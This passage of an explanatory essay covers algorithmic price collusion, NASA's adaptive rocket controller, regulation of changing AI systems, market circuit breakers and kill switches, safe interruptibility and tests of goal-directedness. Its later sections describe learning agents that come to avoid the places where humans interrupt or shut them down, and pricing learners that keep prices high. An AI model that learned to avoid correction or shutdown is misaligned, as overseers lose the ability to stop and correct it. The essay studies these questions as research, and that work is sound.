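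These experiments may exaggerate the risk. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that they usually involve identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real competitors differ in their data, their patience and the models they use.

### The legal problem of agreement

Competition law in most countries bans agreements between competitors, not high prices. A shop may lawfully watch its rival and decide not to undercut it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that US law treats independent algorithms the same way if they never communicate. In a US criminal case against Topkins, a poster seller, sellers on Amazon had agreed on prices and then written code to carry out the agreement. The law could easily handle that case because people had made the agreement.

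In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown made a similar point against the trading study, asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. This is a reasonable objection to the word "collusion", but customers pay the higher price whether or not the word applies.

Courts have recently been willing to find a possible agreement when competitors share a pricing tool. On 29 July 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit found such a claim by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels plausible. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*, by the Taiwanese reporter 何映辰 (2026), reports the guests' allegation that the hotels fed private data on prices and occupancy into a program called Rainmaker and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The court reasoned that software can help competitors coordinate without talking to each other directly, and cited a former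 regulator who compared such software to a person who collects every firm's confidential pricing strategy and tells each firm what to charge.

That reasoning requires an intermediary between the firms. When different firms train their own Q-learners, the two systems share no data or supplier, so there is no intermediary. In Germany, the legal position could therefore depend on whether neighbouring stations used the same software, which the price data do not show.

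One proposal is to ban certain pricing rules instead of looking for an agreement. Clark and Ershov (2023), who also worked on the petrol study, suggest that authorities could test algorithms in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. The test would miss Seller B, which sets random prices, and might wrongly flag a frozen Q-learner whose prices return to the same level after any disturbance. A ban on high prices themselves would avoid both errors, but regulators would have to decide what the competitive price is, and could penalise firms that had done nothing wrong.

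### What prices reveal about strategy

A record of steady high prices is consistent with every mechanism described above, so investigators learn more by intervening, for example by forcing a price up as well as down, or by replacing the rival. Those tests show what a program responds to and whether its behaviour carries over to a new rival.

They don't show directly whether the program is strategic. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a punishing rule by hand into a table the same size as the sellers'. The rule charged the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was too low, and a high price otherwise, so it would punish any rival that undercut it. They had considered how a rival would respond when they wrote the rule, but the program only reacts to the rival's last price.

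A Q-learner's score for a price cut includes the effect of the rival's likely response, but the table does not store that effect separately from everything else that affected profits. When a new rival arrives, the seller keeps using scores it learned against the old one until enough new results have changed them. A strategic seller could revise its forecast of the rival and choose a different price immediately. Doing badly against a new rival is therefore evidence that a seller has no model of its rival, but not proof, because a strategic seller with a poor forecast would also do badly.

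Researchers can work out why a Q-learner keeps prices high by reading its table and update rule. They can't yet read a language model in the same way, so they have to rely much more on its behaviour and on what it writes about its plans.

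## Limiting what an adaptive system may change

A controller that retunes itself can pass its tests and later drift to settings that would fail them. The two main ways to prevent this are to let the system keep changing within limits analysed beforehand, or to freeze it during use and change it only between rounds of testing. The autopilot of the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, is a well-documented example of the first approach.

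### One adjustable number

A rocket's autopilot swivels the engines to correct errors in direction. Engineers usually work out before launch how strongly it should react at each stage of the flight, which works as long as the rocket behaves like their model of it. The designers of a Conestoga rocket launched in 1995 had the wrong frequency for one of the ways it bends. The controller and the bending reinforced each other, and the engine nozzles swung back and forth until the steering system ran out of hydraulic fluid. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) lists this failure among those that an adaptive controller might have prevented.

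NASA's adaptive augmenting control keeps the conventional controller and multiplies its commands by a single number, k, for each axis of motion. When k is 1, the rocket steers exactly as it would without the adaptive part. Leaving out the limits on k and simplifying one filter, the version that flew follows

(1/c)·dk/dt = K_e·y_e − K_s·y_s − (k − 1)

Here y_e grows when the rocket's motion departs from what a reference model predicts, and y_s measures rapid oscillation in the steering commands, usually caused by the rocket bending or its fuel sloshing. K_e and K_s are constants, and c sets the speed of adaptation. The last term pulls k back towards 1.

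If a failure makes the rocket sluggish, so that K_e·y_e stays at 0.6, and there is no oscillation, k climbs towards 1.6 and the rocket steers harder. Once the error has gone, k returns towards 1, losing about 63% of the remaining excess every 1/c seconds. If the rocket oscillates instead, with K_s·y_s at 0.4 and no tracking error, k falls towards 0.6, and the gentler steering may let the oscillation die down.

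The early design kept k between 0.5 and 2. Those limits came from a rule of thumb that a conventional controller must remain stable if its overall gain is halved or doubled, a margin of about 6 decibels each way. The margin normally covers errors in the model. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes the limits as giving some of that margin to the adaptive controller. If the rocket matches its model, a k stuck at either limit should at worst leave the rocket on the edge of instability.

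NASA's engineers summarised their approach as "Do no harm". The adaptive part had to be simple, leave the conventional controller alone when that was working, and be easy to switch off. The engineers deliberately departed from the X-15's adaptive controller, which constantly raised its gain to the edge of instability. Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, argued that the new approach, together with digital filters, eliminated the older system's failure modes.

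The original design was less strict about the upper limit than "Do no harm" suggests. Orr and VanZwieten said designers could set it slightly above the point at which a normal rocket becomes unstable, to give the controller more room in an emergency. A limit that high doesn't guarantee stability by itself, so the rocket's safety also depends on the other terms in the formula bringing k down in time.

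### Checking a gain that moves

Standard stability calculations assume that the controller doesn't change. NASA's other routine check simulated launches while randomly varying about 450 properties of the rocket and its surroundings. These simulations revealed little about the adaptive controller, because the conventional one handled nearly everything and k hardly changed. The 2017 paper describes the additional analyses NASA commissioned, which took a team about two years.

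In one analysis, the engineers held k at different values between 0.5 and 2 and checked the rocket's stability at each. But a system can be stable at every fixed setting and unstable when the setting changes. A playground swing settles down if the child on it stays standing or stays crouched, but a child who alternates between the two at the right moments drives it higher. The engineers therefore also used the circle criterion, a mathematical test for gains that vary over time within a given range. The test may reject a range that is safe. It also assumes that the gain doesn't depend on the rocket's earlier motion, but k does.

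A proof based on Lyapunov's method covered two of the three terms, the one that raises k and the one that returns it to 1, but only after the engineers had modified the algorithm. No known proof technique applied to the third term, which responds to oscillation, so they analysed it with an approximate method.

The engineers measured the benefit by changing the conventional controller's gain in a detailed simulation, with and without adaptation, until the rocket became unstable. Adaptation added an average of 5 decibels of margin, enough to tolerate a further error in the gain by a factor of about 1.8. It also reduced the rocket's tolerance of delay by about 5 degrees of phase, compared with a guideline of 30 degrees, but only when the delay was severe.

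They also simulated 48 extreme scenarios. In one, the rocket's bending made the engines swing until the steering actuators moved more than they could withstand. With adaptation, k fell and the actuators stayed within their limit. VanZwieten and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is limited to failures somebody thought of.

### When a pilot takes over

In 2013, before this assessment, NASA flew a prototype of the adaptive controller on an F/A-18 fighter. The aircraft's computers replaced its normal pitch response with that of the much larger rocket. In each run, the nose came down from about 35 degrees above the horizon over about 70 seconds, while the computers simulated faults such as jammed actuators and sloshing fuel. Over roughly 100 runs, the controller generally worked as its designers intended when the autopilot was steering.

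The results were worse when people steered. In *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, Hanson, Miller and colleagues report 25 runs in which two test pilots controlled pitch by hand, with adaptation on or off. Even with no simulated fault, adaptation increased the pilots' measured workload in three of four comparisons.

The oscillation term caused the trouble. Brisk stick movements fell within the frequencies that the term treats as unwanted oscillation, so the term lowered k. The aircraft then responded less to the stick, the pilot pushed harder, and k fell further. In a run with simulated wind shear and two jammed actuators, k swung between its lower and upper limits, and the pilot rated the resulting oscillation as divergent, meaning it was growing. When he repeated the run with a gentler technique, the problem largely disappeared.

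The pilot's attempts to correct the aircraft weakened its response to him, which breaks the assumption that correction goes unanswered. The controller had no model of a pilot and never went outside its limits. Those limits had to be wide enough to help a failing rocket, but that width also let the controller make the aircraft unpredictable to its pilot. On the X-15-3, very large pilot commands had had the opposite effect, pushing the controller's gain too high.

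Adaptation did help the pilots with some faults. With simulated fuel slosh and no adaptation, one pilot's commands made the sloshing worse until the loads passed the rocket's limit after about 48 seconds. With adaptation on, he finished the run. But Hanson and colleagues recommended against combining adaptation with manual steering unless NASA changed the design, for instance by filtering the pilot's commands. They noted that crews would probably steer by hand only after a failure, when pilots naturally steer more aggressively.

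### What the Artemis flights add

The SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. According to VanZwieten and colleagues, k generally stayed within 10% of 1. It moved further from 1 in yaw about two minutes into the flight, when the two boosters were burning out and their thrust could differ. The engineers had expected this. The flight is good evidence that the adaptive controller does no harm on a healthy rocket, but weak evidence that it can rescue a failing one, because nothing went seriously wrong.

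The flight programme also showed that a limit derived from a stability margin depends on the accuracy of the model used to calculate that margin. *Flight Performance and Stability of Space Launch System Core Stage* (Wall, Russell and colleagues, 2023) describes a ground test firing that revealed noticeable friction in the joints on which the engines swivel. Engineers had long assumed from experience with the Space Shuttle that this friction was negligible. Revised models predicted that it might cause a small, slow oscillation in flight, and NASA accepted the risk. During the flight, k moved more in roll than the earlier simulations had predicted, probably because of the friction, but the effect was harmless.

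Artemis II launched with four astronauts on 1 April 2026. In *Guidance Modifications and Enhancements for Space Launch System Block-1*, Hawkins and Ahmad (2020) wrote that the guidance and control algorithms would be largely similar on the two missions, so the adaptive controller probably flew again. In its first assessment, NASA (2026) reported that the rocket had met its objectives and delivered the Orion spacecraft accurately, but gave no separate results for the adaptive controller.

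### Freezing the system between updates

The second approach is to train a system offline, test it, release a fixed version and repeat this for the next one. The rocket used this approach too, because k could change in flight but the formula and its limits could not. Sloss reports in *NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch* that engineers loaded release 14.2.9 of the flight software in August 2021, 15 months before it flew, while they prepared a separate release for Artemis II. On the first flight, the code that determines when to abort ran but could not trigger an abort, and engineers used the results to set its thresholds for the crewed mission.

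Freezing restores stable behaviour between updates, so a test of version 7 remains informative while that version is running. This is more useful the longer each version runs. The coding model that Cursor retrains as often as every five hours is also fixed between updates, but five hours leaves little time to find a subtle fault.

A frozen system still affects its environment. A recommender influences what its audience likes, and a pricing program affects what its rivals earn. Freezing also preserves whatever the system has already learned. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze their simulated sellers, the sellers kept charging high prices.

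Each retrained system can also change the behaviour it was trained to predict, and an offline test can miss this completely. In the example of a video site with a feedback strength of 1.1, each new version matches the latest viewing records perfectly and passes its test, but its release makes people watch for longer than it predicts. Version 2, for instance, predicts 21 minutes, and people then watch for 33.1. Twenty updates take 20 days if the site updates daily and five years if quarterly. Updating less often gives people more time to notice the growth but doesn't stop it.

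A staged release would catch this fault. If the site gave version 2 to 1% of its users first, engineers would see that those users watched for 33.1 minutes instead of the predicted 21. This works because each viewer responds to their own recommendations. A small release would reveal much less about effects that depend on the whole platform, such as creators making different videos once they learn what the new version promotes.

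### What regulators allow to change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device that uses AI when it approves the device itself. The manufacturer describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan submitted with its first application. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) says such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is dated August 2025.

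Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans before release.

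The manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each covered change, but *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require one. Detecting tumours as well as strokes would probably be too large a change for the plan in this example.

Such a plan limits change by requiring tests, whereas NASA's controller limits the size of one number. The tests can mislead if the device affects the data. Doctors who use the stroke program may write reports that agree with it, and those reports may later be used as the correct answers when the program is retrained. The fixed test set helps if experts labelled it without seeing the program's output.

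European aviation guidance is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze, and excludes systems that keep learning in operation. An airline can still receive an improved model under this approach, but someone has to assess it as a new version. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on a more formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

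The EU's AI Act covers frozen systems as well as adaptive ones, because it defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". For high-risk systems, Article 43 has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't trigger a new assessment.

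Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. This is unusually close to the problem of a learner that changes its own data, but the wording leaves two gaps. It covers only biased outputs, and the predictions in the video example were perfectly accurate on the records at every retraining. It also covers only systems that continue to learn, and a provider could argue that a series of frozen versions does not continue to learn.

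Article 15 doesn't cover many of the systems with the clearest feedback loops, because the Act's high-risk list doesn't include ordinary social media recommenders or petrol pricing software. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. Under that proposal, they would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and by August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

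### Where limits can be calculated

NASA could calculate limits for k because it had equations for the rocket, an established stability requirement and only one number to restrict on each axis. Even so, the 6-decibel margin behind the calculation is a convention that engineers trust from experience. A regulator who requires a stroke detector to find 90% of strokes has no equation for calculating that figure and has to choose it. Clinical evidence, such as how often missed strokes harm patients, can inform the choice.

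In a simple model of a recommender, one can calculate a limit, such as the smallest of Hardt's penalties that makes retraining settle. That limit depends on the strength of the feedback, which on a real site varies between videos and over time. An operator would therefore have to choose a penalty larger than the estimated minimum and accept less accurate predictions. The rocket engineers made a similar trade-off when they gave up some tolerance of delay for a larger gain margin.

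Limiting the prices an algorithm may set can achieve little if nobody knows where to put the limit. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, a price ceiling of 2 would stop prices from spiralling upward as they did between the two Amazon booksellers, but would have no effect on sellers that had learned to charge 1.78. A ceiling of 1.50, just above the competitive price, would bring their prices down. The researchers could calculate the competitive price because they had written the market's demand formula. A regulator looking at real petrol stations would have to estimate it from prices that the algorithms had already influenced.

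## Halting and overriding automated systems

An operator who can't calculate a safe limit in advance can still stop a system that is going wrong. Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically, and trading firms have kill switches for their own programs. This is a lasting remedy only if the system doesn't counteract the correction.

A pause breaks a fast feedback loop and gives slower participants time to return. The fund company's selling program in 2010 tied its sales to recent trading volume. Because nothing trades during a pause, such a program starts again from a low level when the market reopens. But the pause doesn't change its rule, so its sales will grow again if traders still resell each of its contracts more than about eleven times. To reduce the reselling, the market needs buyers who intend to keep what they buy. Many of them are people, who may need minutes to decide whether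 a low price is a bargain or a sign of trouble. The five-second pause in 2010 was too short for that, so if it brought buyers back, the first were probably programs.

### Price bands for single shares

US exchanges introduced simple circuit breakers for individual shares a month after the 2010 crash. From 2013 they replaced these with limit up-limit down. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, by the SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017), describes the system. It uses a share's average price over the last five minutes as a reference, and updates the reference only when the average has moved by at least 1%. It forbids trades outside a band around the reference, usually 5% either side for large companies.

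Suppose the reference price is $100, so nobody can trade below $95. If sellers are offering shares at $95 and no buyer will pay that much, the share enters a "limit state". Unless buyers take those offers or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction that collects orders and fills them at a single price. Because the reference price follows the market, the bands stop sudden moves but not slow ones, so a share could lose a fifth of its value over an afternoon without a pause.

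Moise and Flaherty found that after a pause, prices tended to return to the range the bands had allowed before it. This suggests that many pauses happened because buyers were briefly missing, which is the problem a pause is meant to solve. It doesn't prove that the pauses brought the buyers back, since some prices might have recovered anyway. Moise and Flaherty also found no fall in cancelled trades, a rough measure of obvious pricing errors, compared with the simpler circuit breakers.

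### The morning of 24 August 2015

The bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when US share prices plunged at the opening. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts. About 85% involved exchange-traded products, according to a comment letter to the SEC, *The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*. Most of these products are funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds.

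One of the funds held 100 of the less volatile companies in the S&P 500. The exchange halted it eleven times between 9:30 and 10:30, and the halt times in the letter imply that people could trade it for less than four of the first 66 minutes. Nine of the eleven trading periods lasted 15 to 20 seconds. The limit state alone takes 15 seconds, so the fund must have hit the edge of its band almost as soon as it reopened. At its lowest it was down 46%, while the index it follows had fallen about 4%.

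The pauses gave arbitrageurs time, but at first many couldn't use it. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days. An SEC research note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, reports that by 9:35 the exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Buying a fund is very risky for an arbitrageur who can't trade the shares in it, even if the fund looks cheap.

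By 9:45 the exchange had opened 86% of them, so late openings don't explain why the halts went on so long. The bands may be part of the reason. After a pause, the reopening price becomes the new reference. If that price is far too low, the recovery is also a sudden move and triggers another halt. The letter describes this in a much larger fund, which rebounded by more than 21% within minutes and set off another five-minute pause.

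The market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all US share trading if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, did not trigger. The largest fund tracking the index fell by 7.8%, but the index showed a fall of only 5.2% because it still used Friday's closing prices for shares that the New York exchange hadn't yet opened. One safeguard, the cautious opening, had interfered with two others. The assumption that a system's parts can be treated separately had failed again, this time among safety devices.

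The comment letter blamed the design of the funds. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, pointed out that the heads of two exchange groups blamed the trading rules instead. ICI had an obvious interest in that explanation, but later reforms suggest it was at least partly right. According to ThinkAdvisor's *how exchange rules can ease turbulent markets* (2017), exchanges changed how they set the first reference price of the day, removed the periods in which shares traded without price bands, and standardised automatic reopenings.

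### Halting a whole market

The United States introduced its market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The current version pauses trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, it ends trading for the day. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that the breaker triggered only once before 2020, then four times in ten days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic began. Pauses in single shares also became common that month. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that they affected over 28% of shares listed on the two main exchanges, compared with 1.4% in January.

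Researchers disagree about whether the market-wide halts of March 2020 helped. The WFE, an industry group for exchanges, found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey that there were no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached the threshold for a halt, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Both could be right, because a market that was working before a halt may also work after it. Four halts in one crisis are too few to settle the question.

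Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes how South Korea's exchange first uses "sidecars", which temporarily restrict program trading when futures prices move sharply. If the main share index then falls by 8% for more than a minute, the exchange halts all trading for 20 minutes. It used sidecars and then the full halt on 28 July 2026. The index fell by more than 8% again the next day, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counted that day's halt as the eighth of the year. Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) reports another on 15 October. A halt can interrupt selling that feeds on itself, but it can't remove the bad news behind a fall. News reports attributed the July falls to doubts about spending on AI and, on the first day, to rising oil prices.

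China had a much worse experience with its market-wide breaker, which took effect in January 2016. A 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the market fell by 5%, paused, and reached the 7% limit within seven minutes of reopening. On 7 January trading lasted half an hour in total, as Chen, Petukhov and Wang recount in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2017). The authorities suspended the breaker that day. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and made prices more volatile.

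### The magnet effect

Traders have long suspected that prices fall faster as they approach a circuit breaker, as if it attracted them. To explain this "magnet effect", Chen and his colleagues built a model in which investors disagree about what a share is worth. Suppose the optimists value it at 100 and the pessimists at 90, and the optimists own 80% of the wealth. While the market is open, the price is roughly the wealth-weighted average, 98.

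The optimists have borrowed money to buy extra shares. This is safe while they can sell a little at a time as the price falls. During a halt they could not sell, and if the shares lost enough value before the market reopened, they would be unable to repay. In the model they therefore refuse to hold any borrowed position through a halt. They have to sell the extra shares at a price the pessimists will pay, so the price at the moment of the halt is 90, however little money the pessimists have. If the pessimists owned only 5% of the wealth, the open-market price would be 99.5, and the drop to 90 would be larger.

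The optimists start to reduce their borrowing before the halt, as the price nears the threshold, and their selling pushes the price closer to it. The circuit breaker therefore makes the market more likely to reach the threshold. It prevents some very large daily falls but makes moderate ones more common. Chen and colleagues warn that a regulator who sets the threshold using data from before the breaker existed will underestimate how often the breaker will trigger, and may set the threshold too tight. Recorded prices mislead the regulator for the same reason that they mislead a firm testing a new trading program.

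Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) report in the published version of the paper that market data support the model. Using E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, they found that as the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading grew heavier. The WFE study, however, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. That study covers only four halts, and the WFE, as the exchanges' industry group, has an interest in the mechanism looking good. The E-mini evidence isn't decisive either, because markets also tend to swing more in steep falls when no halt is near.

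China's circuit breaker fits the model well. Its thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to fear being locked in for the rest of the day. Chen advises setting thresholds wider where prices normally swing more, and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on the price alone. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) similarly concludes that circuit breakers can contain a market run but may start one if regulators set them badly.

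The anticipation is largely human. The investors in the model know the rule, expect others to sell when a halt is near, and want to sell first. A program that sells near a threshold probably does so because someone who understood the rule wrote that instruction. The magnet effect therefore shows that correction can change how a market behaves, but because the market includes strategic people, it does not show that a machine without a strategy would respond to correction.

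### Limits and kill switches inside firms

Regulators also require firms to control their own programs. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. These brokers must check orders before sending them, and block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look like mistakes in price or size. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital.

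The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, are more detailed. A firm must set maximum order sizes and price limits for its programs and monitor the programs in real time. It must also have a kill function that can cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at once. Another rule, suited to a failure like that of Knight's router, caps how many times a strategy can repeat before the system shuts it off, and a designated staff member must switch it back on.

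A kill switch stops new losses but doesn't undo old ones. If Knight had pulled one after 20 minutes, it would still have owned many shares it didn't want. Bourgaize Murray adds in *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday* that shutting down a market-maker's systems can make things worse if a quick reaction could have solved the problem. The firm can't adjust its holdings while its systems are off, and other traders have one fewer firm to trade with.

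A reactive program does not adapt to correction, so Knight's router would have followed the same rule after a shutdown as before it. A program that learns from its results may follow a different rule afterward.

### When a learner is interrupted

Interruptions can change a learner because they affect its training data. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or go out and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing for that trip.

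Suppose the robot first chooses whether to sort or go out. Once outside, it can carry in a box for a reward of 1 or return empty-handed for 0. Its records show a shutdown as a return empty-handed. Q-learning, the method used in the simulated pricing programs, scores going out by the value of the best action available next. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually came next. Ignoring discounting and random exploration, the scores settle as follows.

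| Learning rule | Score for sorting inside | Score for going out | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.6 | 1 | Go out |
| Sarsa | 0.6 | 0.5 | Stay inside |

Under Sarsa, the robot learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it, although it has no model of those people and no concept of being switched off. Its table holds only a score of 0.5 for going out, and the score would be the same if the rain had stopped the motor. The assumption that a machine does not adapt to being corrected therefore fails here, even though the robot is not strategic. The assumption would hold again under the other learning rule.

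Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if the effect of interruptions on what it learns fades with time, so that it ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't. A small change fixes Sarsa by making the learner update its score after an interruption using an action it would have chosen itself, not the one the operator forced on it.

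These proofs require the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, so operators can't interrupt it every time from the start. In the example, the robot gets the experience it needs on dry days. The guarantee covers only the eventual result of learning, so interruptions may still distort the scores of a robot that has made only a few trips. The result also depends on how the system records an interruption. If it logged that the robot had carried a box and earned nothing, even Q-learning would average those zeros into its score for carrying, and the robot would stay inside.

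### Which learning rules take overrides into account

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to overrides of any kind, including fixed constraints and physical damage. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard description of a learner that moves between situations, takes actions and collects rewards. Normally the learner's own rule, π, determines the probability of each action. They add a function

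P(a | π, s)

which is the probability that action a actually happens in situation s when the learner follows π. For example, the robot's rule might be to carry a box whenever it is outside. The rule gives carrying a probability of 1, but because of the shutdowns P is only 0.5. Langlois and Everitt call this a modified-action Markov decision process.

They proved that learning rules which usually lead to the same behaviour can lead to different behaviour once overrides are possible. Q-learning still learns the behaviour that would be best without overrides. Methods that search for whatever earns the most reward take overrides fully into account. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variants and favour the best. In the warehouse, such a method would compare 0.6 for staying in with 0.5 for going out, and the robot would stay in. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps, but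 not for an override of the action it is currently choosing.

The population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested also selects learners by their results, so adding it to Q-learning could probably restore the sensitivity to interruptions. A developer who wants a learner to disregard interruptions therefore has to examine the whole training process, including any step that picks the best-scoring version.

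Orseau and Armstrong left open whether developers could easily make policy-search methods interruptible. These methods adjust a learner's behaviour directly towards higher reward. Langlois and Everitt's result is discouraging for those that use only total reward, but the question remains open for other policy-search methods. It matters more now than it did in 2016, because developers commonly use these other methods to train language models.

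If the robot disregards overrides when it learns, it will keep going out in the rain and somebody will have to keep fetching it. But the operator can see that the problem is still there, whereas adapting to overrides may hide it. Kenton and colleagues, who redrew this kind of process as a causal graph, note that a learner will generally do worse if it ignores information about how its decisions get overridden. Developers who judge learners only by reward will therefore tend to choose ones that adapt to overrides.

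A learner that ignores overrides can also ignore damage to itself. In Langlois and Everitt's tests, the algorithms that ignored interruptions also walked into a hazard that made their later movements partly random. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes avoid this by recording damage as a consequence of the learner's action and an interruption as an override. Designers may also want a learner to take some interruptions into account. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a robot is shut down at two o'clock every night and should prepare by leaving its work in good order.

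The person who interrupts a system isn't always the one who chooses how it learns. A company that shuts down its own robots can pick a suitable learning rule, but an exchange that halts a market has no say over how the programs trading on it learn. A trading firm whose program has lost money in halts will want the program to learn from those losses. Such a program could learn to sell as prices approach a threshold because holding had lost money in similar conditions, even if it had no information about circuit breakers. Its selling would add to the magnet effect, and in the price data it would look much like selling by a trader who feared being locked in.

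## Tests of goal-directedness applied to these systems

If a program sells as prices near a circuit breaker, an observer can say either that it follows a rule linking certain prices to selling or that it wants to get out before trading halts. Early cybernetics would have called the program purposeful if its behaviour looked directed at a final condition. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's more practical standard is whether describing the system as wanting something helps to predict what it will do. In what he called the intentional stance, the observer assumes that the system has certain beliefs and desires and expects it to act on them rationally. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which the observer predicts from what the makers built the system to do.

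### Predicting a machine from its goal

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A program that plays games well is easier to describe by its goal. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo was a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. Dennett thought the thermostat was the simplest artifact for which the intentional stance works. Its mechanical description, "heat when the room is below the setting", is about as simple as its goal description, "keep the room close to the setting".

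By this standard, the fund company's 2010 selling program resembles the stone. The rule "sell 9% of the last minute's volume" predicts its sales closely, but the description "it wants to sell 75,000 contracts" doesn't predict how fast it will sell them.

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. They gave equal weight beforehand to two hypotheses, that a system is an agent with a goal or a device that reacts mechanically, and applied Bayes' rule:

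P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One test compared two hypotheses about a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle chose each move from a table, using only its last move and what was directly in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, it headed for one of the balloons and made occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent hypothesis made its path about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis did. When it ran in circles or turned at each wall, the device hypothesis explained the path better. The agent hypothesis was still the better explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach. The method gave random moves a 92% probability of coming from a device, since it has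 no third option.

Kenton and colleagues object that a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice gives an observer too little behaviour to compress into a goal. They also object that the method uses only what a system actually did, so an observer can mistake luck for purpose. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything designed to do so.

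### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule linking what it observes to what it does, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. In what follows, "goal-directed" describes a system that would change its behaviour, towards some outcome, if its actions came to affect that outcome differently.

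Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it goes where it chose, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30, so it should choose right. Changing either probability reverses the answer, and changing both restores it.

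| p (goes where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance if it chooses right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |

A mouse that runs right out of habit would do as well as an agent in the first and last rows, so an experimenter has to change the probabilities one at a time. The experimenter also has to keep the new odds for many trials, so that the mouse can find out about the change, and record the choice it settles on. Even a clever mouse could not adapt if the ice changed for one trial without warning.

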